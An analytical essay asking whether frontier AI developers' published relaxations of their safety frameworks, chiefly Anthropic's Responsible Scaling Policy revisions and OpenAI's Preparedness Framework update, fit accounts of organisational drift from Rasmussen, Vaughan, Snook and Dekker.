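# Whether publicly announced relaxations of AI safety commitments are a case of unnoticed drift

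## Safety frameworks and the question their revisions raise

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do at the time. The best known are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The term has no fixed technical meaning. Sixteen companies signed a pledge around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as models that handle many kinds of task and equal or surpass the most advanced ones in existence, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

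Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These risks include help with building biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

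METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and has tracked them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists nine elements that recur across them. Most of the companies name capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. They also describe how and when they will test for those levels, how they will stop users from misusing a model, and how they will protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. All twelve companies provide for updating their framework, while nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development.

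### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, a promise to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, and to delay if they are not. The promise to delay is the pause commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, explains its appeal as a compromise. People who expect dangerous models next year can back the same promise as people who never expect them, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond the testing.

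Testing is the hard part, because nobody can run the ideal experiment. According to the primer, researchers would give determined people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers instead run approximations, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, most often, sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close, so these question sets are less informative about stronger models.

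Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, defines its CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. This help is measured against what the same people could manage with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start.

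Under that version, a model got a full assessment only if it was markedly more capable than the last model fully assessed, or if it had accumulated six months of improvements. In practice, "markedly more capable" meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Staff then had to map the ways an attacker might use the model, test it without the safety training that could hide its capabilities, and forecast how much better it might do by the next assessment. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

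Crossing CBRN-3 triggered two sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The first covered use of the model and called for several layers of defence against misuse, testing by people trying to get through them, quick repair of any jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) and continuing monitoring. The second was a security standard, which covered theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

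If those safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard was met. Anthropic thought the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company consults on changes to the policy.

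Other companies describe the same threshold in different words. In the passages METR collected, OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is additional expected harm "at severe scale". Words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

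### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the earliest framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by August 2024, when METR first compared the frameworks. The Seoul pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, did much to turn a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. Its sixteen signatories, later joined by four more, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

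*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists the same twelve companies with published frameworks in its March and December editions. Between the two editions, Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 2.0 to 3.0, OpenAI issued a Version 2, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped the word "draft" from its framework. Publication is also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still defines its own thresholds.

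### What an outsider can see of a revision

The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to change and promised to explain the changes publicly, "including their reasons". A company that publishes a revision with an explanation is therefore, among other things, keeping that promise.

At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a version number and an effective date. There were nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. Many versions come with a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion, and each has an entry in a dated changelog at the back of the document. Large changes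 may also get a blog post, such as the one in February in which Anthropic (2026) explained some of its thinking behind version 3.0.

Anthropic now publishes periodic assessments of the dangers its own models pose, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The company also keeps a public list of safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified".

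This is a lot of disclosure, but it is uneven. In May, Anthropic's (2026) revision page had redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, though a redline of a complete rewrite would mark most of the text as changed. The changelog entry for 3.0 is a couple of sentences and a link to the blog post, so a reader who wants to know exactly what was removed has to compare the two texts.

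Doing so turns up small differences. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before any changes took effect, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows it to publish on the day they take effect. This difference hardly matters, but the changelog does not list it.

Summaries are also the company's own description of what it did. Anthropic said on the revision page that neither of the April 2026 updates to the policy's text significantly changed its substance. In the changelog, Anthropic again called the changes mostly clarifications, but added that one, to the threshold for automated AI research, involved "some substantive changes". With a redline, a reader can judge which description is more accurate.

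A redline also shows only changes to the published text. For understandable reasons, Anthropic kept confidential its list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would worry it under CBRN-3. If the company had shortened that list, the public document would have looked the same.

### Promise, safeguard and test

Here, a relaxation is a change that makes a commitment less demanding, whether or not current safeguards change. An announced relaxation is one that the company discloses when making the change. Many revisions are not relaxations. Version 3.2, for example, tightened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

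When a company relaxes something, it matters a great deal which part it relaxes. It may relax the promise (what it says it will do once a model reaches a threshold), the safeguards in use (the filters, access controls and security that operate today), or the test (the evaluations and judgement used to decide whether a model has reached the threshold). It can relax any of these without relaxing the others.

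Anthropic's current policy loosens a promise but keeps the safeguard. For models that can help novices with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But it now presents the fuller set of measures it thinks each threshold calls for as recommendations to the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. Based on the published text, someone who attacked the company's misuse filters just before and just after that change would have had no reason to expect a different result.

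The May 2025 revision, by contrast, kept the promise that a model past CBRN-3 would get ASL-3 protection but narrowed what that protection had to cover, excluding sophisticated insiders from the security standard. In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. An outsider can follow that argument and see that the required standard narrowed, but can't tell from the changelog whether the company's actual security became weaker.

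Changes to the test are the easiest to overlook because they look like routine technical updates. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It disclosed at the same time that its latest round had finished three days late, and argued that the short interval had led to rushed work. That may well be right, since a careful test twice a year could catch more than a hurried one every quarter. But a company has to act on its promise only when the test result requires it, so a company with a lax enough test can fully comply with its promise without ever having to act.

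The test also involves more judgement than the word suggests. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Judgement can also lead to a more cautious conclusion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared its current AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, although in a document dated the day before it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

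### Why published relaxations are a puzzle

Drift is a well-known explanation of how organisations get into disasters. They move gradually towards danger without the people involved recognising that they are doing so. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, and Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, each described this pattern. AI companies' step-by-step loosening of safety commitments resembles drift, except that many of the steps come with a version number, an effective date and a published explanation.

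Outside readers have also been unsure how to judge Anthropic's revision. GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but in the same analysis it worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Announced relaxation may still be drift, because people can know that they have changed a rule without recognising that the change brings them closer to danger. It may instead be a deliberate response to competition by people who understand what they are giving up and have decided that being the only company to keep the commitment would be worse. Or it may show that people are still aware of the safety limit, since a company that publishes each change lets its staff and everyone else see how far the limit has moved.

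## What people fail to see in Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts

In Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts of drift, people know that something has changed, but not how much closer to an accident their choices have brought them. The workers Rasmussen describes know that they take shortcuts. The NASA staff Vaughan studied signed and filed their decisions to keep flying with a part that kept coming back damaged.

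### Rasmussen's model of migration

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, asked why large accidents kept happening despite efforts to make designs safer. Accident reviews often name human error as a decisive factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen thought this explained little, because people at work almost never follow their instructions exactly. The person writing an instruction tends to think about one task, but the person following it has several to do at once. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. So after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule, but that person was often following established practice.

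Rasmussen wanted to know what pushes behaviour in one direction rather than another. His model starts with the space of all the ways people could do a job and still get it done. Three boundaries enclose this space. The organisation fails economically past the first, because the work costs too much. The workload past the second is more than the staff will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or the safety boundary, and an accident may follow if people cross it in a way they cannot reverse.

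Inside the space, people try out different methods as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compares this variation to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. On its own it would have no overall direction, but two steady pressures, which he calls gradients, act on it. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes the work away from economic failure and towards efficiency. Staff find an effort gradient themselves, as they notice which methods take less effort. Together, the two gradients push the work towards the safety boundary, a movement Rasmussen calls migration.

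Suppose a technician has two checks to make, and one of them has never revealed a fault. On a busy day the technician skips that check, nothing goes wrong and the job finishes early. After enough busy days, skipping it becomes routine. The technician knows the check is gone, and the manager, pleased with the time saved, may know too, but neither can tell how much protection they have lost.

Part of the trouble is that savings are much easier to see than risks. An airline can measure an early arrival at once, as Dekker points out in *Why we need new accident models*, but it is much harder to work out how much safety it gave up to arrive early. If the aircraft landed safely, the decision looks safe.

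Safety campaigns push against the pressures from cost and workload. Rasmussen calls this a counter-gradient, and he expected it to work only while it was kept up, because those pressures are constant. In his diagram, the campaigns create a perceived boundary of acceptable performance some way inside the real one, which leaves a margin for error. People steer by the perceived boundary because it is the one they know about. If it gradually moves towards the real one, they can go on respecting it while the margin shrinks.

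The limit a company writes down for what it will accept is a perceived boundary of this kind. It may lie well inside the safety boundary, or the company may have mistakenly set it outside. A wider margin doesn't guarantee safety either, since Rasmussen expected people to adapt to it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, may offset some of the extra safety by driving less carefully.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a system-dynamics version of Rasmussen's model, a computer simulation of how quantities build up and feed back on one another over time. When the simulated organisation was under pressure to improve performance, its boundary of acceptable performance drifted, and it could end up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of catastrophic failure. In a variety of scenarios, the simulations matched the behaviour Rasmussen had described.

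The simulation is a useful check that the forces Rasmussen named are enough to produce the pattern. It is weak evidence about real organisations, because the modellers built it from his own account. But it shows that the accepted line can move along with the behaviour, which is easy to miss in the diagram. An organisation that measures itself only against that line could pass every check while drifting towards an accident.

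### Why layered defences hide their own decay

Rasmussen had two reasons for thinking that people in a modern industrial system usually cannot see how close they are to the limit of safe operation, and both come from the way engineers make such systems safe.

Designers of hazardous systems rely on defence in depth, building in several protections so that an accident requires more than one to fail. The drawback is that nothing happens when a single protection lapses, so a worker who disables an alarm in a plant with three other safeguards gets no sign of having done anything dangerous. Rasmussen regarded safety as a control problem, like keeping a boiler at the right temperature, and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Redundant defences remove some of the most natural measurements, the small mishaps from which people would otherwise learn that they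 had gone too far.

The defences also depend on one another. How far one person can safely relax a precaution depends on whether colleagues elsewhere have kept up theirs, so the safety boundary can move without that person doing anything. Two departments might each drop a precaution that would have been harmless to drop if the other had kept its own. For this reason, Rasmussen expected layered defences to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates.

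Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. His diagram includes causes far removed from the crew who left the doors open. The ferry was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry carried excess passengers. Operations managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked. They did so under time pressure and relied on unsafe rules of thumb.

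Several of these people could have known that they were leaving little margin for safety. Someone handling cargo might know that the trucks were heavy, and someone selling tickets might know that the ship was overfull. But neither could easily know how stable the ship was once the shipyard, the truckers and the schedulers had all made their own decisions. An investigator can later trace how all these decisions combined, but Rasmussen says that nobody in a single department could see this at the time.

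Rasmussen argues that if one trigger for an accident like this had been absent, another would have come along later. That is plausible for a ship run in this way, but hard to test. He also reads the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as cases of migration under competitive pressure. All of these cases ended badly, so they cannot show how many organisations move towards the boundary under similar pressure and then stop or turn back.

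An outside regulator can look across departments, but Rasmussen found that in shipping the same pressures also affected the supervisors. During the depressed market of the 1980s, competition kept insurers and national authorities from acting as an effective check. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and the two groups did not keep legislators properly informed.

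Rasmussen thought that where accidents are too rare and too terrible to learn from, as with nuclear meltdowns, operators had to rely on models that predict how an accident could unfold, and keep checking that each defence worked as well as the model assumed. A system can go for years without an accident even though several of those assumptions have stopped being true.

Rasmussen treated ignorance as only part of the explanation. He asked separately whether decision makers have the right priorities and whether they are aware of the safety constraints, and someone with bad priorities could approach a boundary while seeing it clearly. But he considered making boundaries visible the most promising remedy, which suggests he thought people often could not see them.

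### The rules that NASA followed

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its solid rocket boosters, had failed to hold back hot gas. NASA had been finding O-ring damage on returning boosters for years. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident portrayed NASA's managers as knowingly taking a chance and breaking the agency's own rules to keep to the schedule.

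Vaughan started from the same belief. She was looking for an example of organisational misconduct, and the commission's report seemed to fit the amoral calculator model, in which people break rules because they expect to gain more than they lose. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. She had over 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and 2,500 pages of testimony from the commission's hearings. She also did her own interviews. Nearly 60 per cent of the people the government investigators interviewed had never testified before the commission.

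In the thirteenth month of the project, Vaughan compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had done what the rules required. Her hypothesis "went into the trash can", and she began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters since 1977.

NASA's waivers show how an outsider could misread the record. In 1985, after extensive O-ring damage on one flight, managers placed a launch constraint on the boosters. The manager of the booster project then waived it before each later flight up to *Challenger*, without fixing the underlying problem. Members of the commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, however, a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the formal exception that could follow. Engineers had to assess the risk, and somebody had to sign and record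 the waiver.

The language in the files caused similar trouble. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" in the engineers' charts for the boosters and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in charts for other shuttle components. A 1981 NASA document explained that because the shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that before each launch they had to decide whether that risk was acceptable. To insiders, the phrase meant that the engineers had followed the safety procedure.

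Even "catastrophe" was a bureaucratic term for what would happen if a part failed, and NASA had put over 700 shuttle parts in the same category as the boosters. When the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly used the word in a 1985 memo, the commission took it as a dramatic warning, but according to Vaughan, Boisjoly's colleagues read it as a routine statement about that category of part.

Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. This does not mean that the rules were good or the engineering was sound. Her best evidence for what people believed is the paperwork from before the accident, since anyone who testified afterwards had an obvious reason to say that the shuttle had seemed safe. The extensive paperwork shows people repeatedly considering the damage and writing down why they thought it was acceptable.

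### How each acceptance became the next baseline

Decisions about the boosters followed five steps. Engineers found a signal of potential danger, typically O-ring damage on a returned booster. NASA officially acknowledged it. The engineers reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations. NASA then officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes, so they had to wait for the boosters to return before judging whether a fix had worked.

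The original design allowed for no O-ring damage, so the first damaged O-ring was plainly a departure from it. The engineers accepted the damage because they concluded that a secondary O-ring would seal the joint if the primary one failed. After that, they expected erosion and judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Each safe flight seemed to confirm their judgment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), reporting on the loss of a second shuttle, compared NASA's growing body of experience to an elastic waistband that expanded to fit larger and larger deviations.

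Engineers also learn through this same cycle. Nobody can foresee everything about a new machine, and a team that grounded it after every surprise would never fly it. To the people making the decision, relaxing an overly cautious standard can look identical to taking a step towards an accident, because both come with evidence, an analysis and a safe flight afterwards. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare the latest decision with the original standard as well as with the previous decision, and ask whether the reasons for the original standard still held.

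The pattern of damage did not prompt such a comparison. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls some of the signals mixed and others weak. The signals were mixed when engineers found damage, traced it to a local cause (even a piece of lint could damage an O-ring) and fixed it, and then several flights came back clean. A weak signal came in January 1985, when a shuttle sat on the launch pad through three nights of about 20°F (−7°C) and then came back from its flight with the worst O-ring damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold but thought Florida was unlikely to have such a run of freezing nights again, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data.

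By the middle of 1985, O-ring erosion was happening on every flight, and the engineers had come to see it as routine. They had introduced a procedure to make sure the O-rings sat in the right position, knowing that it made erosion more likely. They thought this was a good trade because the secondary O-ring was a backup. They had predicted the erosion, so when it came they took it as evidence that they understood the joint.

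Each of these decisions seemed unremarkable on its own, but together they had what Vaughan calls a "cumulative directionality", which the people making them recognised only in hindsight. This is her clearest statement of what went unseen. People could see the decisions they were involved in, but nobody was looking at the overall direction.

On the eve of the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by teleconference. The contractor's engineers wanted to stop the launch but could not make a convincing case with the charts they had. After the accident, as Vaughan recounts in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, two of the commission's investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a conclusive correlation. The engineers had the data to make the same comparison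 that night, but nobody thought of doing it.

### Why knowing about the damage was not enough

NASA had many people whose job was to catch this sort of problem, and they failed even though the damage was widely known. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history, and that what mattered was how they defined the risk.

Before each launch, the shuttle went through a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, in which people from outside a team attacked its analysis. At the lowest tier, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the case had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and contradictory data and doubts had dropped out. Senior officials therefore knew about the erosion but depended on the booster team to tell them what it meant. External safety panels were more independent, but they inspected only occasionally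 and tended to hear about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

Money and schedules made it harder to overturn the team's judgement. NASA had won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that frequent flights would largely pay for it. The agency still stopped flying when it found a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it would not delay flights for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. NASA's technical culture also required numbers, so an engineer who felt uneasy about the O-rings but had no analysis showing they were unsafe had no accepted way to make that unease a reason to stop.

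Some engineers were uneasy, and concerns grew during 1985. Boisjoly objected more vigorously than anyone to the *Challenger* launch. When he read Vaughan's manuscript, he was angry and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since an account of how a culture shapes perception can easily neglect the people who resisted it. But Vaughan's evidence shows that the same engineers had certified the boosters as an acceptable risk on earlier flights. By her account, all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters, not a disaster. The one who feared a disaster had said nothing during the call because NASA's norms about who should speak discouraged it.

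An organisation can therefore drift while some of its members are worried. For the drift to continue, the organisation must still officially judge the risk acceptable, because that judgement determines what it does next.

The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 looked very similar. Foam had broken off the external fuel tank on earlier flights, and on *Columbia*'s last mission a piece of it struck the wing. In October 2002 a large piece had hit another shuttle's booster, and managers gave the event a lower classification than comparable earlier foam losses. NASA recorded the downgrade, as it had recorded its waivers for the O-rings. But the *Columbia* board noted that it found no paper trail of growing concern like the one the booster engineers had left before *Challenger*. The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker evidence than a fully independent body's would be, because she worked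 on its staff as a researcher and writer.

### Where Snook and Dekker differ

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In his account, each unit gradually replaces the written procedures with habits that suit its own work. Its members may know their own habits very well, but they don't see that other units have changed too. When the units suddenly have to work together, each relies on the others to follow rules that they have stopped following. In this account, some of the changes themselves go unseen, but only by people outside the unit that made them.

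Sidney Dekker, a researcher in aviation safety, makes a broader claim. He describes drift into failure as a slow movement towards the edge of safe operation and says of the people involved that "often they do not even see it". Yet the steps in his main example were anything but hidden. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after a jackscrew assembly, the threaded mechanism that adjusts the angle of the tail, wore out and failed. It needed regular grease. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended lubricating it every 300 to 350 flight hours, and the interval then grew as follows:

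| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (every eight months) |

The airline also lengthened the interval between wear checks, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. As Dekker tells it, each extension made sense to those who approved it, nobody broke a rule, and even the regulator agreed to the longer intervals. A mechanic who skipped a 2,500-hour check before 1985 could have been responsible for a reportable incident, but by 1996 going past 2,500 hours without a check was normal and approved. Nobody had to record the wear measurements, so there was no running total to notice.

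The official changes also made ordinary lapses more dangerous. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had greased the jackscrew adequately at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the 1985 schedule, missing one service would have meant a gap of 1,400 hours. This again illustrates Rasmussen's point about layered defences. A longer interval may have been safe as long as mechanics never missed a service, but the people who set the interval could not see whether mechanics were missing any.

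*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 studies of high-risk industries. The main themes it links to normalisation of deviance are risk normalisation, production pressure, organisational culture and a lack of negative consequences. The lack of negative consequences fits the O-rings and the jackscrew well, since both held up for years. A qualitative review can identify conditions that often accompany normalisation, but it does not measure how likely an organisation under those conditions is to have an accident.

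### Four things that may go unseen

When someone says that an organisation did not notice it was drifting, they could mean any of four things.

Rasmussen and Vaughan could mean that people did not notice the change in their own actions. For example, a team might let a check lapse without anyone deciding to drop it or realising it had gone.

"Unnoticed" could mean that people did not see a change as a departure. NASA's engineers knew how much O-ring erosion they were accepting. At first they also knew that it violated the design, but once they had accepted it, they saw further erosion as normal for the joint.

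People may also fail to see where the safety boundary is. The engineers believed that the secondary O-ring would hold, and they were wrong. On the ferry, the boundary depended on what half a dozen departments had done, and no department knew what all the others had done.

Finally, people may not see how much many steps add up to. A lubrication interval went from 300 to 2,550 hours in steps such as the modest one from 1,000 to 1,200, so nobody ever had to approve the whole increase.

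The four accounts need different combinations of these:

| Account | The act | Its status as a departure | The location of the safety boundary | The sum of many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Can be known | Can be known | Unseen | Unseen, especially across departments |
| Vaughan | Known and documented | Unseen once the group has accepted it | Unseen | Unseen across launches |
| Snook | Known within a unit, unseen by others | Can be known | Unseen | Unseen across units |
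| Dekker | Known and approved | Unseen once it becomes the norm | Unseen | Unseen across years |

Rasmussen's row needs a qualification, because cost and workload would push people towards the safety boundary even if they could see it. Migration therefore doesn't require ignorance. It becomes drift when people don't recognise where they are heading.

None of the four accounts requires people to be unaware of what they are doing. Vaughan's comes closest to ruling out such unawareness, because NASA accepted risks largely by writing decisions down and getting people to sign them. A signed waiver or a published changelog is therefore good evidence that an organisation knew what it was changing, but it doesn't show whether the organisation was drifting. To tell, one would also need to know whether its staff had a sound basis for saying where the safety boundary lay, and whether anyone had compared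 their current position with the original one.

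## Commitments that companies relaxed in public, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so anyone can compare a promise from 2023 with its replacement. OpenAI announced the main changes to its Preparedness Framework in a single post in April 2025. Both companies loosened their promises about future models far more than the safeguards on models already in use.

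### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A program that only played chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

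Each level required more protection than the one below it. Anthropic promised to pause work on more capable models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". An ASL-3 model required enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic also promised not to release such a model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

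Anthropic did not yet know what ASL-4 should involve, so it promised to define the tests for that level before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level. The company would then always have the next set of rules written before it needed them.

Anthropic assessed a model's danger compared with a world without other advanced AI systems, and explained in a footnote that it did so to avoid a race to the bottom. Under this standard, a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one too.

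According to GovAI, a narrow exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. A competitor with poor safeguards would not have been enough.

### More flexible rules in October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The announcement, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced". The changelog, which Anthropic still reprints in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows where the flexibility came in:

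| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to replicate autonomously | Triggered ASL-3 safeguards | Triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards |
| Choice of tests | Anthropic specified them in advance | Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| Margin for error | A sixfold buffer in the testing method | Informal estimates of how much models will improve |
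| ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed controls | Overall standards, with more freedom in how to meet them |
| ASL-3 models for internal or trusted users | Intensive expert testing | Access controls and monitoring |
| ASL-2 security | Covered scaled attacks and distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) | Covers neither |

The clearest relaxation is the change to the autonomy threshold. In 2023, Anthropic was committed to putting stronger safeguards in place if a model showed early signs of replicating itself. Under version 2.0, the company would do further testing once a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aimed to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 security standard by then. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the original level of ability called for ASL-3.

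Other changes are harder to classify. When Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, it gained room to choose convenient ones, but it also took on the burden of proof. A fixed test can go out of date and miss a new danger. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and required formal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

Most of the table concerns tests, or safeguards that Anthropic was not yet required to use. But the last row concerns ASL-2, the standard that already applied to all of the company's models at the time. Anthropic said these models were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter. It did not say whether it had removed any actual protection, and a company can drop a requirement and still do what it called for.

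### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors in October 2024. In the wording that GovAI quotes, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

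In 2023, a clause in Anthropic's policy let it loosen its commitments only if a competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From 2024, the competitor only had to be about to build a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, which could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic put the 2024 clause in a footnote and left the revision out of the changelog's list of the most notable changes. As GovAI points out, the clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought the pause commitment was binding.

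OpenAI announced its own competitor clause more prominently, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), although under the bland heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It attached four conditions:

- It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
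- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause is stricter about timing than Anthropic's 2024 clause, because OpenAI has to wait until a competitor has released a system, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a competitor was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's rules also require it to publicly announce any relaxation it makes under the clause.

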